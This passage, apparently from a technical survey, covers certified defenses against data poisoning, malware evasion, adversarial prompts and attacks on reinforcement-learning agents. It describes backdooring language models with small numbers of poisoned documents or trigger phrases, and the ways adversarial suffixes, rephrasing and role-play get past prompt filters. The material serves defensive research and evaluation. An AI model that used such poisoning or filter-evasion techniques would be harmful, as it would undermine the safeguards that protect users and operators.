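The median DPA certificate on CIFAR-10 covers nine insertions, or 0.018% of the training set. That percentage is more than 100 times the 0.00016% that was enough to backdoor the largest language model, but nine insertions is far fewer than the 250 poisoned documents used in that attack. If the number of poisoned documents determines whether an attack works, a certificate stated as a percentage can look much stronger than it is.

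However, larger training sets could help the defender. If partition size and vote shares stay the same, DPA's certificate and the limit in the Lethal Dose Conjecture both grow in proportion to the training set, while the number of documents the attacker uses stays at 250.

The experiments also suggest that changing one model takes far more than the single document that DPA assumes. Suppose a builder splits the largest model's 260 billion tokens into 20 partitions of 13 billion, about as many tokens as the standard 600-million-parameter model was trained on. If the 250 poisoned documents fall at random, each partition gets 12 or 13 of them, well below the 100 that failed to poison a model in the experiments. An attacker who knew the hash could target a majority of 11 partitions, but would need 2,750 documents to place 250 in each. This extrapolates from one attack, and a better attack might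 need fewer documents. DPA's proven guarantee would cover at most ten poisoned documents.

The builder also has to decide what counts as one sample. Anthropic points out that an attacker who is sure of getting one web page into the training set can make that page longer. DPA's certificate still holds if the hash assigns whole pages to partitions. If the software cuts pages into pieces before assigning them, one long page can reach every partition. Fitting a tokenizer, the program that divides text into tokens, to the whole training set would void the certificate for the same reason as whole-set normalization.

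### Bounding when the attack happens

An attacker who can keep posting can exceed any limit on the number of poisoned samples. In *Temporal Robustness against Data Poisoning*, Wang and Feizi (2023) therefore limit the time of the attack instead and let the attacker insert or remove any number of samples within that time. They measure an attack in two ways.

- **Earliness** is the time from the first poisoned sample to the end of data collection.
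- **Duration** is the time from the first poisoned sample to the last.

Earliness and duration both include the first and last periods. If data collection ends in December and the attacker was active in August and September, the earliness is five months and the duration is two.

Their defense, temporal aggregation, replaces DPA's hash with the calendar.

1. Divide the data into periods, such as months.
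2. At the end of each period, train one new classifier on the latest n periods.
3. Classify new inputs by a majority vote of the k most recent classifiers.

An attack with an earliness of τ periods can reach only the τ newest classifiers. The certificate assumes that all of these vote for the rival. The answer c is safe if, for every other class c′,

$$n_c^{\text{old}} \ge n_{c'}^{\text{old}} + \tau + \mathbf{1}[c > c'],$$

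where the counts include only the k − τ oldest classifiers and the last term accounts for ties.

An attack with a limited duration could have happened at any time, so the check has to try every starting period. An attack lasting τ periods can affect up to τ + n − 1 neighboring classifiers. This formula has the same form as column smoothing's m + s − 1, with the attack's duration τ replacing the patch width m and the length n of each classifier's training window replacing the visible strip's width s.

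Suppose 12 classifiers, each trained on a different month of data, vote on a headline. The ten oldest vote "politics" and the two newest vote "world news", which would win a tie. If an attack began within the last five months, it can affect only the five newest classifiers, so "politics" still wins by at least 7 to 5. An attack that began six months ago could produce a 6–6 tie, so the certificate for earliness (how long ago the attack began) is five months. A three-month attack at any time leaves "politics" ahead by at least 7 to 5. A four-month attack on the older classifiers could produce a 6–6 tie, so the certificate for duration is three months. The duration certificate can never be larger than the earliness certificate, because an attack that began within the last τ months also lasted at most τ months.

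Wang and Feizi tested the method on 191,939 headlines that the news site HuffPost published from February 2012 to December 2017, in 41 categories. They tested on headlines from the last 35 months, using only classifiers trained on earlier months. Each classifier was a linear layer on top of RoBERTa, a pretrained language model whose weights stayed fixed. A single classifier trained on the most recent month was 54.09% accurate.

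With one month per classifier and 24 classifiers, they certified a sizable share of the headlines against attacks that began up to 8 to 11 months earlier, or that lasted up to 6 to 9 months, with little loss of clean accuracy. No certificate in this setting can exceed 12 months, because a longer attack could reach more than half of the classifiers. The guarantee covers only the monthly headlines, not RoBERTa's own training data, where poisoning would affect all 24 classifiers.

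Old classifiers are less useful when the subject changes quickly. Training on the last 12 months instead of only the last month reduced accuracy on world news from 59.00% to 25.56%, but raised it on travel from 52.30% to 62.26%. Longer training windows also weaken the duration certificate, because each poisoned month then affects more classifiers. Using more classifiers strengthens both certificates but slightly reduces accuracy.

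The method suits a system that its builder already updates regularly. It requires training only one new classifier per period, and the older ones remain in use. Classifying an input takes k votes, but classifiers that share a fixed network such as RoBERTa need to run that network only once.

The proof assumes that an attacker cannot date a sample outside the period of the attack. The attacker can delay a genuine sample by blocking it and reposting it later, but cannot backdate anything. HuffPost's publication dates probably meet this condition, but dates printed on a web page may not, because whoever runs the page can set them to anything.

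An attacker can add a comment this month to an article from 2015. If the dataset builder dates the whole page 2015, the poison gets a date from long before the attack began. Wang and Feizi suggest the time of first collection as one possible timestamp. A builder using it for web pages would need to give each changed version of a page a new date. The guarantee still doesn't cover an attacker who posts steadily for years.

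### What a certificate means for generated text

A classifier returns one label, but a language model writes one token at a time, and each token depends on those before it. *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* therefore defines two guarantees. Stability means no attack up to the stated size can change any of the first L tokens. Validity means no such attack can make the model produce a particular harmful token or phrase. Stability is stricter than many uses require, since changing "You should clean the surface" to "To clean the surface" violates it even though the advice is the same.

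The models in the ensemble write a response together by voting on each token, and the winning token is added to the shared text before the next vote. The certificate for a sequence is the smallest certificate among its tokens. If the first three tokens have certificates of eight, five and six changes, the three-token sequence is certified against up to five. With five or fewer changes, the first token stays the same, so the models vote on the second after the same text as before. The second token therefore stays the same too, and so does the third.

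Suppose 20 models vote on the first word of a reply to a harmful request. "Sorry" gets 12 votes, "I" gets six and "Sure" gets two. Changing four votes is enough for "I" to overtake "Sorry", by 10 to 8. For "Sure" to win, six votes must move to it from "Sorry", leaving "Sure" with eight votes and the other two words with six each. The validity certificate is therefore larger than the stability certificate. Targeted Partition Aggregation calculates the validity certificate by moving votes to the target from the leading token until that token is level with the second, then from both, and so on until the target wins.

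The published formula for this calculation mistakenly returns the number of votes the target needs to reach, instead of the number of votes that must change. In the example, it gives seven, although six changes are enough. The two numbers are equal if the target starts with no votes, but otherwise the formula can certify a response that is not safe. A short program can avoid this error by moving one vote at a time to the target from whichever other token leads. If the experiments used the formula as printed, the published validity figures may be somewhat too high.

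The experiments split a set of human preferences between pairs of responses into 20 partitions and trained a copy of the same pretrained model on each. These are the results for OLMo-1B, which has about one billion parameters.

| Guarantee | 1 change | 5 changes | 9 changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| First token cannot change, ordinary vote | 94.6% | 70.2% | 45.5% |
| First token cannot change, Run-Off Election | 100% | 96.3% | 62.0% |
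| Average number of tokens that cannot change, ordinary vote | 6.14 | 1.44 | 0.50 |
| Average number of tokens that cannot change, Run-Off Election | 8.09 | 3.65 | 0.80 |
| First token of the unwanted response cannot win | 100% | 99.1% | 54.8% |

The guarantee of identical text lasts only about six to eight tokens, even against one change. Run-Off Election helps much more here than it did with images, probably because models choosing among thousands of tokens spread their votes more widely, which leaves more votes for the second round to use.

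Alternatively, the models can vote on whole phrases. Each model generates, say, five tokens on its own, and the most common phrase wins. For validity certificates, this reduces the computation by a factor of about the phrase's length. But outputs with the same meaning and different wording count as votes for different phrases, so long phrases can lead to weak certificates.

### Tool calls and a measured attack

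The largest certificates are for choosing software tools, a task with 50,000 training examples covering 150 tools. The same study split these examples among 500 copies of a one-billion-parameter model, fine-tuning each copy on 100. The median response was certified against 249 changes, or 0.5% of the training set, just below the maximum of 250 for 500 partitions. That is more than the 50 to 90 examples that Souly and colleagues needed to backdoor GPT-3.5 Turbo, although the model and the task were different.

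This median measures how stable a response is, whether or not the response is right, so it is not comparable with the medians for images. The ensemble chose the correct tool 67% of the time, compared with 40% for the model before fine-tuning. The comparison leaves out a model fine-tuned on all 50,000 examples, so the accuracy lost by splitting the data is unknown.

Running the 500 models one after another on a single graphics card took 150 seconds per response, compared with 0.3 seconds for one model. Running them in parallel could restore the original speed but would need far more hardware. Fine-tuning only the last three layers let the models share the earlier ones and made responses about six times as fast, but reduced accuracy to 54% and the median certificate to 163 changes.

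The study then tested a real attack on the 20-partition models. The attack poisoned about 10% of the preference data so that a trigger phrase would make the model mention a chosen name or topic. For OLMo-1B with "Trump" as the target, it succeeded 35.7% of the time against a single model and 1.49% against the ensemble. Across all three models and four targets, the highest success rate against an ensemble was 5.73%, compared with 48.9% for the single model in the same test.

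The certificate doesn't explain this drop, because poisoning 10% of the data would put poisoned examples in practically all 20 partitions. Voting may have helped, but each model in the ensemble also trained for only 250 steps, compared with 5,000 for the single model, so it may not have learned the backdoor. Testing the attack on a single model trained for 250 steps on one partition would show how much of the protection came from voting.

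### The cost of 20 partitions

Partitioning is also practical in fine-tuning because each model trains for only 250 steps. Twenty models take 5,000 steps in total, the same as one ordinary model. The builder can also keep one copy of the pretrained model and store only a small set of added weights for each partition. Most of the extra computation comes after training, because every response requires 20 models to vote.

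In pretraining, each model has to learn the language itself from its own partition. The table applies the rule of 20 training tokens per parameter to a 13-billion-parameter model. It assumes that training computation grows with the number of parameters times the number of tokens, and that the computation for each generated token grows with the number of parameters.

| Plan | Tokens per model | Parameters per model | Training computation | Computation per generated token |
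|---|---|---|---|---|
| One ordinary model | 260 billion | 13 billion | 1 | 1 |
| 20 large models on split data | 13 billion | 13 billion | 1 | 20 |
| 20 small models on split data | 13 billion | 650 million | 1/20 | 1 |
| 20 large models, each with a full-sized partition | 260 billion | 13 billion | 20 | 20 |

Splitting the existing text requires no extra training computation, but it produces worse models. The large models would be trained on only one token per parameter, a twentieth of what the rule recommends. The small ones would have enough text for their size, but a vote among 650-million-parameter models is unlikely to write as well as one model 20 times as large. Keeping the original model's quality requires the last plan, which uses 5.2 trillion tokens of text and 20 times the training computation.

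Even then, 20 partitions can certify against at most ten poisoned documents. Certifying against 250 takes at least 500 partitions and a unanimous vote. Splitting the 260 billion tokens 500 ways would leave 520 million per model, enough for only 26 million parameters. Partitioning is therefore feasible for fine-tuning but not currently for pretraining. The fine-tuning certificate covers only the fine-tuning data, and a backdoor already in the pretrained model would be in all 20 copies.

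### When the data is too sparse to split

Fine-tuning can work with small partitions because the model has already learned most of what the task requires during pretraining. Graph neural networks usually lack this advantage. They classify linked items, such as research papers that cite one another, and often have few labels to learn from. *Certifying Graph Neural Networks Against Label and Structure Poisoning* shows how partitioning fails on one such dataset, Cora-ML, which contains 2,810 papers on seven subjects and has 843 labels available for training. Splitting those labels into 80 partitions leaves about ten for each network, and accuracy falls from 78.77% to about 40%.

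Splitting the links among partitions is no better. Cora-ML has 7,981 links, so each of 800 partitions gets about ten, and most papers in each partition have no links. The vote becomes less accurate than an ordinary network that ignores links, which reaches 74.02% accuracy and is unaffected by any attack on them. A certificate against changed links is therefore useful only if it certifies more than 74.02% of papers.

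The study makes up for the loss by generating extra training data for each partition from the data it already has. When the labels are suspect, each partition can still use all the links and the papers' contents. It passes its few labels along the links to neighboring papers and keeps the 50 most confident guesses for each subject. It then trains a network on this larger set and adds the network's most confident predictions as labels. When the links are suspect, each partition trains a network on its few links and the trusted labels, then adds links between papers that the network confidently places in the same subject.

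The certificate remains valid because, as in SS-DPA, no partition uses another's suspect data. One flipped label may now produce many wrong guesses, but they all stay in one partition and affect only one vote. With the added data, clean accuracy on the graph datasets typically returned to between 70% and 80%, and certified accuracy fell much more slowly as the attack grew.

The repair works only if linked items usually belong to the same class. In tests on artificial graphs, it began to help when about 60% of the links joined items of the same class, and gave strong results above 70%. Generating links also becomes slow on large graphs, and did not scale to a network of 169,343 papers. If both labels and links are suspect, the small datasets allow only about ten partitions, and hardly any predictions can be certified against even one change.

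## Certifying malware detectors, control policies and prompt filters

The patch and poisoning certificates each cover one answer about one image. An attacker can make a program or prompt longer by adding to it, and a game-playing agent makes hundreds of decisions in a row. The Maryland researchers adapted their procedure to these cases, but the guarantee differs between them. For a prompt filter, the certificate rules out only one kind of mistake, and for an agent, it covers the total reward rather than any single action.

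### Malware: voting over windows of bytes

A static malware detector classifies a program from its bytes without running it. MalConv, a neural network that takes up to 2 MB of raw bytes, is a standard example. Attackers can fool it by adding or changing bytes that don't affect what the program does. *DRSM* (Saha, Wang and colleagues, 2023) protects MalConv with a one-dimensional version of column smoothing. In its threat model, the attacker can change one contiguous run of bytes in any way.

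1. Pad a short file with zeros or cut off a long one, so that every input is 2 MB long.
2. Split the input into n windows of w bytes that don't overlap. (Column smoothing uses every starting position, but a 2 MB file has about two million of them.)
3. Classify each window with a MalConv network trained on windows, and return the majority answer. A tie counts as malware.
4. A run of p bytes touches at most Δ = ⌈p/w⌉ + 1 windows. Certify the answer "malware" if it leads by at least 2Δ votes, and "harmless" if it leads by more than 2Δ.

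With 24 windows, each is about 85 KB long. Suppose 17 vote "malware" and 7 vote "harmless". The lead of ten is enough to withstand changes to any five windows. A run of up to about 340 KB overlaps at most five, so altering it cannot change the answer.

The table compares different numbers of windows. The last two columns show how often two real attacks made the detector accept malware it had previously caught.

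| Windows | Clean accuracy | Certified, 80 KB run | Certified, 240 KB run | Header extension succeeds | Code displacement succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (MalConv) | 98.6% | – | – | 98.0% | 89.5% |
| 4 | 98.2% | 12.2% | 12.2% | 72.0% | 42.0% |
| 8 | 97.8% | 40.9% | 40.9% | 78.0% | 35.5% |
| 12 | 95.9% | 46.2% | 32.9% | 12.5% | 12.5% |
| 16 | 93.3% | 49.2% | 31.8% | 2.0% | 5.5% |
| 20 | 91.2% | 52.7% | 38.8% | 1.5% | 1.0% |
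| 24 | 90.2% | 54.0% | 45.1% | 1.0% | 1.0% |

Clean accuracy falls as the windows get shorter, because a short window of a malicious program may contain nothing suspicious. Saha and colleagues state that their models certify 37% to 64% of files against a 200 KB change, but their table of test results supports only 12% to 47%.

The certified figures combine malware and harmless files, although only the malware needs protection. With four windows, a harmless file can never have a large enough lead to be certified, so the 12.2% of files certified must all be malware. The test files come from a collection with equal numbers of both kinds, so about a quarter of the malware is certified. With more windows, harmless files can be certified too, and they could account for much of the 54%. A builder should calculate certified accuracy on malware alone.

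The certificate covers bytes that the attacker overwrites, and bytes added at the end of a short file, which only replace padding. The proof doesn't hold for insertions near the start of a file, although Saha and colleagues count these as covered too. If an attacker inserts 4 KB there, every later byte moves by 4 KB and the contents of all the windows change. The header extension attack in the table makes this kind of insertion. A DPA certificate breaks in the same way if training samples are assigned to partitions by their position in a file. *Certified Adversarial Robustness of Machine Learning-based Malware Detectors via (De)Randomized Smoothing* (2024), which also votes over chunks of a file, treats insertion and overwriting as separate kinds of attack.

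*RS-Del* (2023) avoids fixed positions by deleting bytes at random. Its certificates cover attacks up to a certain edit distance, which is the number of bytes the attacker inserts, deletes or replaces anywhere in the file. If the random deletion removes every inserted byte, the remaining bytes could equally have come from the original file. When each byte has a 99% chance of deletion, 50 inserted bytes all disappear from 61% of the randomly shortened copies, but 500 all disappear from only 0.7%. This type of certificate therefore suits small changes in many places, while DRSM's suits one large block.

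Malware authors can alter code throughout a program by code displacement, which moves instructions to new places and links them with jumps. This can affect every window, and DRSM's certificate doesn't cover it. Code displacement rarely succeeded against DRSM with 16 or more windows, but Saha and colleagues limited the changes to 1% of the file's size. Their appending attack added only 10 KB, much less than the certificates allow. Low success rates for such small attacks don't show how well the detector would withstand larger ones. *Towards Certified Malware Detection* (2026) compares a smoothed classifier with its base classifier on clean data and under synthetic noise.

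### Prompt filters: erasing what the attacker added

The operator of a language model can screen prompts with a filter that labels each one harmful or safe. Attackers get past such filters by adding text to a harmful request, often gibberish found by automated search. *Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting* (Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues, 2023) presents a defense called erase-and-check. Its simplest form assumes that the attacker adds text only at the end.

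1. Choose d, the largest number of added tokens to defend against.
2. Run the filter on the whole prompt, then again with the last token erased, the last two erased, and so on up to d.
3. Label the prompt harmful if the filter flags any of these versions.

Suppose the filter flags a request, and an attacker adds six tokens to it. When erase-and-check removes those six tokens, the filter receives the original request and flags it. Erase-and-check then flags the whole prompt, whatever the filter answers for the other versions. It therefore detects attacked prompts at least as often as the filter detects the same prompts without an attack. The same argument works for a filter that sometimes changes its answer, using the probability of detection instead of a yes or no.

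Measuring the certified detection rate therefore requires only running the filter on ordinary harmful prompts, without any attacks. With Llama 2 as the filter, the rate was 92% on 520 prompts from AdvBench, a public collection of harmful requests. DistilBERT, a much smaller language model that Kumar and colleagues trained for this task, detected all 120 of its test prompts. By the 95% confidence bound used in randomized smoothing, that result supports a rate of at least 97.5%.

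A majority vote would give much weaker guarantees. If an attacker adds 20 tokens and d is 20, only one of the 21 versions is free of them, and the attacker may be able to make the filter accept the other 20. Kumar and colleagues prove that a majority rule cannot certify additions longer than d/2. Erase-and-check can act on a single flag because it isn't designed to avoid flagging harmless prompts.

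A filter that flags everything would have a certified detection rate of 100%, so the rate means little without the number of false alarms. Each extra version the filter checks adds another chance of a false alarm, and the number of versions depends on where the attacker may add text. These are the numbers of versions for a 15-token request with 20 added tokens.

| Where the attacker may add up to 20 tokens | Versions to check |
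|---|---|
| At the end | 21 |
| In one block anywhere | 511 |
| Scattered anywhere | 29 billion |

For one block of up to d tokens in a prompt of n tokens, the number of versions to check is roughly proportional to n × d, so a 1,000-token prompt with d = 20 requires nearly 20,000. The number grows roughly as (n × d) to the power k for k blocks, and as n to the power d for d scattered tokens. With the DistilBERT filter, Kumar and colleagues needed 0.3 seconds per prompt to cover one block of up to 30 tokens, but 28 seconds to cover six scattered tokens.

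False alarms were rare in these tests. The DistilBERT version accepted 118 of 120 harmless prompts (98.3%) when it erased single blocks of up to 30 tokens, though with this sample the true false-alarm rate could be as high as 5%. The test prompts were also short and easy, such as a request to describe the life of Marie Curie. Llama 2 accepted at least 97% of harmless prompts when it erased tokens only from the end, but its accuracy fell faster when it had to check blocks anywhere in the prompt.

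Erasing words from a prompt causes some false alarms. "Tell me how to kill a background process" is harmless, but erasing the end leaves "Tell me how to kill". To prevent this, Kumar and colleagues trained DistilBERT to accept shortened versions of harmless prompts. That training could also make the filter miss a harmful request with similar wording. Testing the filter on short harmful requests and on harmless ones that contain alarming phrases would check for both kinds of error.

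Kumar and colleagues also tested three faster versions that give no guarantee. The test used an automated attack that reduced the DistilBERT filter's detection rate to zero by adding 20 tokens.

- **RandEC** checks a random 30% of the shortened versions. It detected more than 90% of the attacked prompts in under 0.03 seconds each. The exact original would be in the sample only about 30% of the time, so the filter must also have flagged versions with a few tokens too many or too few.
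- **GreedyEC** repeatedly erases the token whose removal makes the prompt look most harmful. It detected 94% after nine rounds.
- **GradEC** uses the filter's gradients to choose which tokens to erase. It detected 76%.

The certificate applies only if the original request is still in the prompt word for word. The filter cannot recover a request that an attacker has rephrased, translated or spread over several messages. Role-play scripts that get a model to ignore its rules can also be far longer than 30 tokens. The certificate also does not stop an attacker from getting a harmless prompt rejected. Kumar and colleagues consider that attack pointless, since users have no reason to block their own requests. However, if a prompt includes a web page or an email, whoever wrote that text could add words that trigger the filter.

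### Control policies: an attacker who reacts

A reinforcement learning agent repeatedly receives an observation, such as a frame of a video game, and chooses an action. Its policy is the rule that turns observations into actions, and its score is the total reward over a whole game, or episode. Kumar, Levine and Feizi (2021), in *Policy Smoothing for Provably Robust Reinforcement Learning*, consider an attacker who alters the observations. The attacker has one L2 budget B for the whole episode:

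$$\sqrt{\lVert\epsilon_1\rVert_2^2 + \lVert\epsilon_2\rVert_2^2 + \cdots} \le B,$$

where ε₁ is the change to the first observation, ε₂ the change to the second, and so on. With B = 0.5, the attacker could make one change of size 0.5 or 100 changes of size 0.05.

The defense adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to each new observation before the policy receives it. The agent doesn't take a majority vote over many noisy copies, so the defense requires hardly any extra computation during play.

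The usual smoothing proof does not apply to an episode, even if all the observations are treated as one long input. The proof compares two round clouds of noisy copies, one shifted by a fixed attack. In an episode, the attacker can watch how the agent responds before choosing the next change. Suppose an agent moves left when its first noisy observation is high and right when it is low. After seeing the move, the attacker can raise the second observation in the first case and lower it in the second. Part of the cloud then moves up and part moves down, so it no longer has the round shape that the proof requires.

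Kumar and colleagues repair the proof in two steps. They first show that random choices don't help the attacker, because at least one fixed set of choices does as much damage as the average. They then work backward from the end of the episode. Once the earlier events are fixed, so is the attacker's remaining budget, and the remaining noise has the same spread in every direction. The worst possible damage then depends only on the combined size of the remaining changes. In the worst case, an attacker who splits that budget between the last two steps does no more damage than one who uses it all on the earlier of the two.

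Repeating this argument moves the whole budget to the first observation, where the attacker has nothing to react to yet. The ordinary proof then applies. If some outcome, such as winning, has probability p without an attack, its probability under any attack within the budget is at least

$$\Phi\!\left(\Phi^{-1}(p) - \frac{B}{\sigma}\right),$$

where Φ converts a distance on the standard bell curve back into a share. An agent that wins 95% of its noisy games still wins at least 74% when B equals σ.

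To certify total reward, Kumar and colleagues apply the bound to the chance of reaching each possible score. Suppose an agent can score up to two points, and it scores at least one in 95% of games and two in 80%, for an average of 1.75. If B is half of σ, these shares can fall no lower than 87% and 63%, so the average stays above 1.5.

Earlier methods certified every action separately, so one uncertified action could make the whole guarantee useless. Policy smoothing certifies the average reward instead, which allows some actions to change. In the video game Pong, for example, a wrong move matters little while the ball is traveling away from the player's paddle. But the certificate doesn't guarantee that any particular action is safe or that any particular episode goes well. The average reward can stay high even if the attacker occasionally causes a disaster, unless the reward penalizes disasters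 heavily.

Kumar and colleagues tested four simple games, calculating certificates from 10,000 episodes of each. In a one-point version of Pong and in Cartpole, where the agent balances a pole on a cart, the guaranteed average score was higher than an unprotected agent's score under a real attack. The smoothed agents also withstood attacks larger than their certified budgets, but it isn't clear whether the certificate was too cautious or the attack too weak.

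The method failed on a full game of Pong, which continues until one player has 21 points. The proof must cover games in which one early change can ruin the rest of the game, but in Pong each point is almost a fresh start. An attacker who needs a change of size 0.1 to win one point needs a total of 0.5 to win 25 points, because L2 size grows with the square root of the number of points. To certify against 0.5, the defender would have to add five times as much noise to every frame, but the agent tolerates no more noise than before. Kumar and colleagues construct a game in which the bound is exact, so no certificate can be larger without assumptions about the game. *Reward Certification for Policy Smoothed Reinforcement Learning* (2023) instead uses optimization to find a lower bound on the average reward directly.

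The certificates still do not cover attacks on the agent's surroundings. An opponent can confuse an agent by behaving strangely, without tampering with its observations, and a sticker that stays in view uses up some of the L2 budget in every frame.

### Certifying average accuracy when the data changes

Data can also change without an attacker. Saha and colleagues found that a MalConv network trained on files collected in 2017 and 2020 wrongly flagged 12.2% of harmless programs collected in 2022. In *Certifying Model Accuracy under Distribution Shifts*, Kumar, Levine, Tom Goldstein and Feizi prove a limit on how much such a change can reduce a classifier's average accuracy. They measure the change by the Wasserstein distance, which here is the average distance the inputs must move to turn the old collection into the new one.

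The classifier adds noise to an input once and returns the answer for that single copy. If moving an input by a distance t changes the distribution of its noisy copies by at most ψ(t), its chance of a correct answer also changes by at most ψ(t). For Gaussian noise and L2 distance,

$$\psi(t) = 2\,\Phi\!\left(\frac{t}{2\sigma}\right) - 1.$$

Each further increase in t adds less to ψ(t), so for a given average distance ε, the average loss is largest when all inputs move equally far. Average accuracy therefore falls by at most ψ(ε). With σ = 0.5 and ε = 0.25, the loss is at most 19.7 percentage points, so a classifier that was 80% accurate stays at least 60.3% accurate.

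This threat model lets an attacker distribute the changes unevenly, leaving alone images that the classifier already gets wrong and making larger changes to those that are easy to attack. An ordinary certificate sets a fixed limit for each image. The average guarantee also takes far less computation. For a CIFAR-10 classifier, the calculation took about 25 seconds with 100,000 noisy samples, and each later prediction takes one run of the network. But the guarantee doesn't protect any particular image, and the classifier may give different answers when it processes the same image twice.

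For some changes, the right noise eliminates the loss. A hue shift rotates every color in an image by the same angle around the color wheel. If the classifier first rotates the hue by a random angle, the original and the shifted image produce the same set of noisy copies. Certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 87.9% for hue shifts of any size. For changes in the strength of the red, green and blue channels, the classifier keeps one channel at random and rescales it, which gave a certified accuracy of 87.1%.

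The bound also works in reverse. Someone might alter published photographs slightly so that a model trained on them does well on other altered photographs but badly on clean ones. If the average change is small and the model uses smoothing, its accuracy on altered photographs it wasn't trained on gives a lower bound on its accuracy on clean ones. In tests on CIFAR-10, smoothing kept the two accuracies similar even under large alterations but substantially reduced overall accuracy.

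The builder has to choose the kind of change in advance. The hue certificate doesn't apply if the images also become slightly blurred, because no rotation of the colors turns a sharp image into a blurred one. Changes in weather or facial expression have no simple formula, and Kumar, Levine, Goldstein and Feizi leave them to future work. New software presents the same difficulty, since nobody has a formula that turns the programs of 2020 into those of 2022.

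## Judging what a reported certificate is worth

Papers on certified robustness usually lead with the certified accuracy at one attack size. Before relying on that figure, an evaluator needs to know how many certified answers are correct, whether a certificate can be false, and whether there is a mathematical limit on its size. It also matters what drawbacks the defense has and whether it covers the attack the user is worried about.

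### Unchanged answers can be wrong

A certificate guarantees only that the answer stays the same. In their 2025 position paper, Cullen and colleagues argue that it therefore measures the distance to the nearest input with a different answer, although researchers often describe it as the distance to the nearest adversarial example. If an attacker has already altered the image, the classifier may get that nearest input right, and the certificate then guarantees the attacker's answer. As an extreme case, they imagine a classifier that gives one class 75% of the votes on every input. With Gaussian noise of σ = 0.5, it would certify every image to an L2 size of 0.34 without having learned anything.

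This also happens with real classifiers. Ghiasi, Shafahi and Goldstein (2020), in *Breaking certified defenses*, found that altered images could receive a wrong answer with a certificate as large as those of natural images. The certificates were still true, because the alterations were larger than the certified size. Cullen, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Et Tu Certifications*, found that seeing the certificates helps attackers succeed with smaller changes. They advise releasing only the predicted class, because anyone who knows the vote shares and the noise level can calculate the certificate.

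Certified accuracy counts only correct answers, so measuring it requires labelled images. After deployment, the operator can see which answers have certificates but not which are correct. In *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski, 2026), a smoothed ResNet-50 certified 70.1% of ImageNet images at L2 size 0.14, but its certified accuracy was 56.1%. One in five certified answers was therefore wrong, although nobody had attacked the images. At size 0.75, one in ten was wrong.

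Two classifiers can have similar certified accuracy but differ greatly in how often their certified answers are wrong. At size 0.25, the ResNet-50 had a certified accuracy of 53.6%, and a larger vision transformer had 55.2%. But 30% of the transformer's certified answers were wrong, compared with 17% of the ResNet's.

Zargarbashi and colleagues give a better argument for using certificates in deployment. The system computes a certificate for the image it receives, whether or not someone has altered it. If the attacker's change is within the certified size, the original image is just as close to the received one, so both get the same answer. If that answer is wrong, the classifier would have made the same mistake on the original image. This argument requires the certificate to cover the reverse of the attack. Reversing a patch attack takes another change in the same region, but reversing an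 insertion takes a deletion, so a certificate against insertions has to cover deletions.

This reply answers much of the criticism. Cullen and colleagues argue that the only dependable information is the absence of a certificate, but they accept that the guarantee holds if the attacker stays within the limit. An evaluator can't tell from a certificate whether an attacker has exceeded that limit, and should therefore ask what prevents a larger attack. The evaluator should also ask for both the certified accuracy and the share of inputs certified. Dividing the certified accuracy by the share certified gives the proportion of certified answers that are right.

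### Exact and probabilistic guarantees

Randomized smoothing estimates vote shares from a sample, so an unlucky sample can produce a false certificate. Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026), in *LipNeXt*, consider this unacceptable where security is critical, even though smoothing methods usually keep the error rate below 0.1%. At that rate, a million certificates could include 1,000 false ones. They add that lowering the error rate requires many more noisy copies, and that most tests have used 1,000 images or fewer because of the computation involved. With 1,000 images, a certified accuracy near 50% has a margin of error of about three percentage points.

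The objection about the error rate is weaker than it looks. If 10,000 noisy copies all agree, Gaussian smoothing certifies a radius of 3.20σ with a 0.1% chance of error. Cutting that chance to one in a million reduces the radius only to 2.99σ, and doubling the number of copies restores it. If a certificate is false, the stated radius is too large, but an attacker still has to find a change that works.

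Hu and colleagues avoid sampling by building a network whose scores can't change faster than its input. In the simplest case, a positive score means "cat" and a negative score means "dog". If the score is 0.3 and can change by no more than the L2 size of the attack, one run of the network is enough to prove that no attack smaller than 0.3 can change the answer.

The restriction lowers accuracy. Their largest network, with two billion parameters, had a clean accuracy of 57.0% on ImageNet and a certified accuracy of 41.2% at L2 size 0.14. The smoothed ResNet-50, which is far smaller, reached 60.0% and 56.1%. The test sets differ, but 15 points of certified accuracy is a lot to give up to eliminate an error rate of 0.1%.

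Many of the Maryland group's certificates have no sampling error, because the classifier counts every vote:

- **No sampling error:** column and block smoothing, deep partition aggregation (DPA) and its successors, temporal aggregation, the DRSM malware detector and the 2021 method for L1 attacks. Erase-and-check also belongs here if its filter always gives the same answer to the same text, although the reported detection rate comes from a sample of prompts.
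- **Probabilistic:** randomized ablation, Wasserstein smoothing, policy smoothing and the bounds on average accuracy when the data changes.

A certificate without sampling error can still be conservative, and it depends on correct code. Cullen and colleagues point to differential privacy, a field with similar proofs, where researchers found attacks that exploit the way computers round numbers. That field now has OpenDP, a shared library whose developers check both the code and the proofs. Cullen and colleagues want something similar for certified robustness.

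An evaluator can test the code by attacking certified images with perturbations no larger than the certified size. A single successful attack disproves an exact certificate. With probabilistic certificates, one successful attack in several thousand may be within the stated error rate, so the evaluator has to compare the number of successful attacks with that rate.

### The curse of dimensionality

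The robustness that randomized smoothing can certify has a mathematical upper bound when the attacker may change every pixel slightly. Kumar, Levine and colleagues (2020) proved this in *Curse of Dimensionality on Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Robustness* for attacks measured in L-p norms, a family that includes L1, L2 and L-infinity. The L-p size of an attack is the p-th root of the sum of the sizes of its changes, each raised to the power p. As p grows, the largest change dominates the sum, and L-infinity is the limit.

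Suppose the defender adds independent noise with standard deviation σ to each of an image's d color values. Let p₁ and p₂ be the vote shares of the two leading classes, with p₁ at least one half. If the certificate depends only on these shares, its radius can't exceed

$$\frac{\sigma}{2\sqrt{2}\;d^{\frac12-\frac1p}}\left(\frac{1}{\sqrt{1-p_1}}+\frac{1}{\sqrt{p_2}}\right).$$

For p above 2, the exponent of d is positive, so the ceiling falls as images get larger.

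The proof uses a classifier that adds up all d values and picks a class based on the total. Independent errors partly cancel, so the noise in the total has a standard deviation of only σ√d. An attacker who raises every value by ε moves the total by εd. Changing the answer requires εd to be a few times σ√d, so ε needs to be only a few times σ/√d. A certificate based only on vote shares must hold for every classifier with the same shares, including this one.

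Gaussian noise comes close to the ceiling. For p of 2 or more, it certifies a radius of

$$\frac{\sigma}{2\,d^{\frac12-\frac1p}}\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_1)-\Phi^{-1}(p_2)\right).$$

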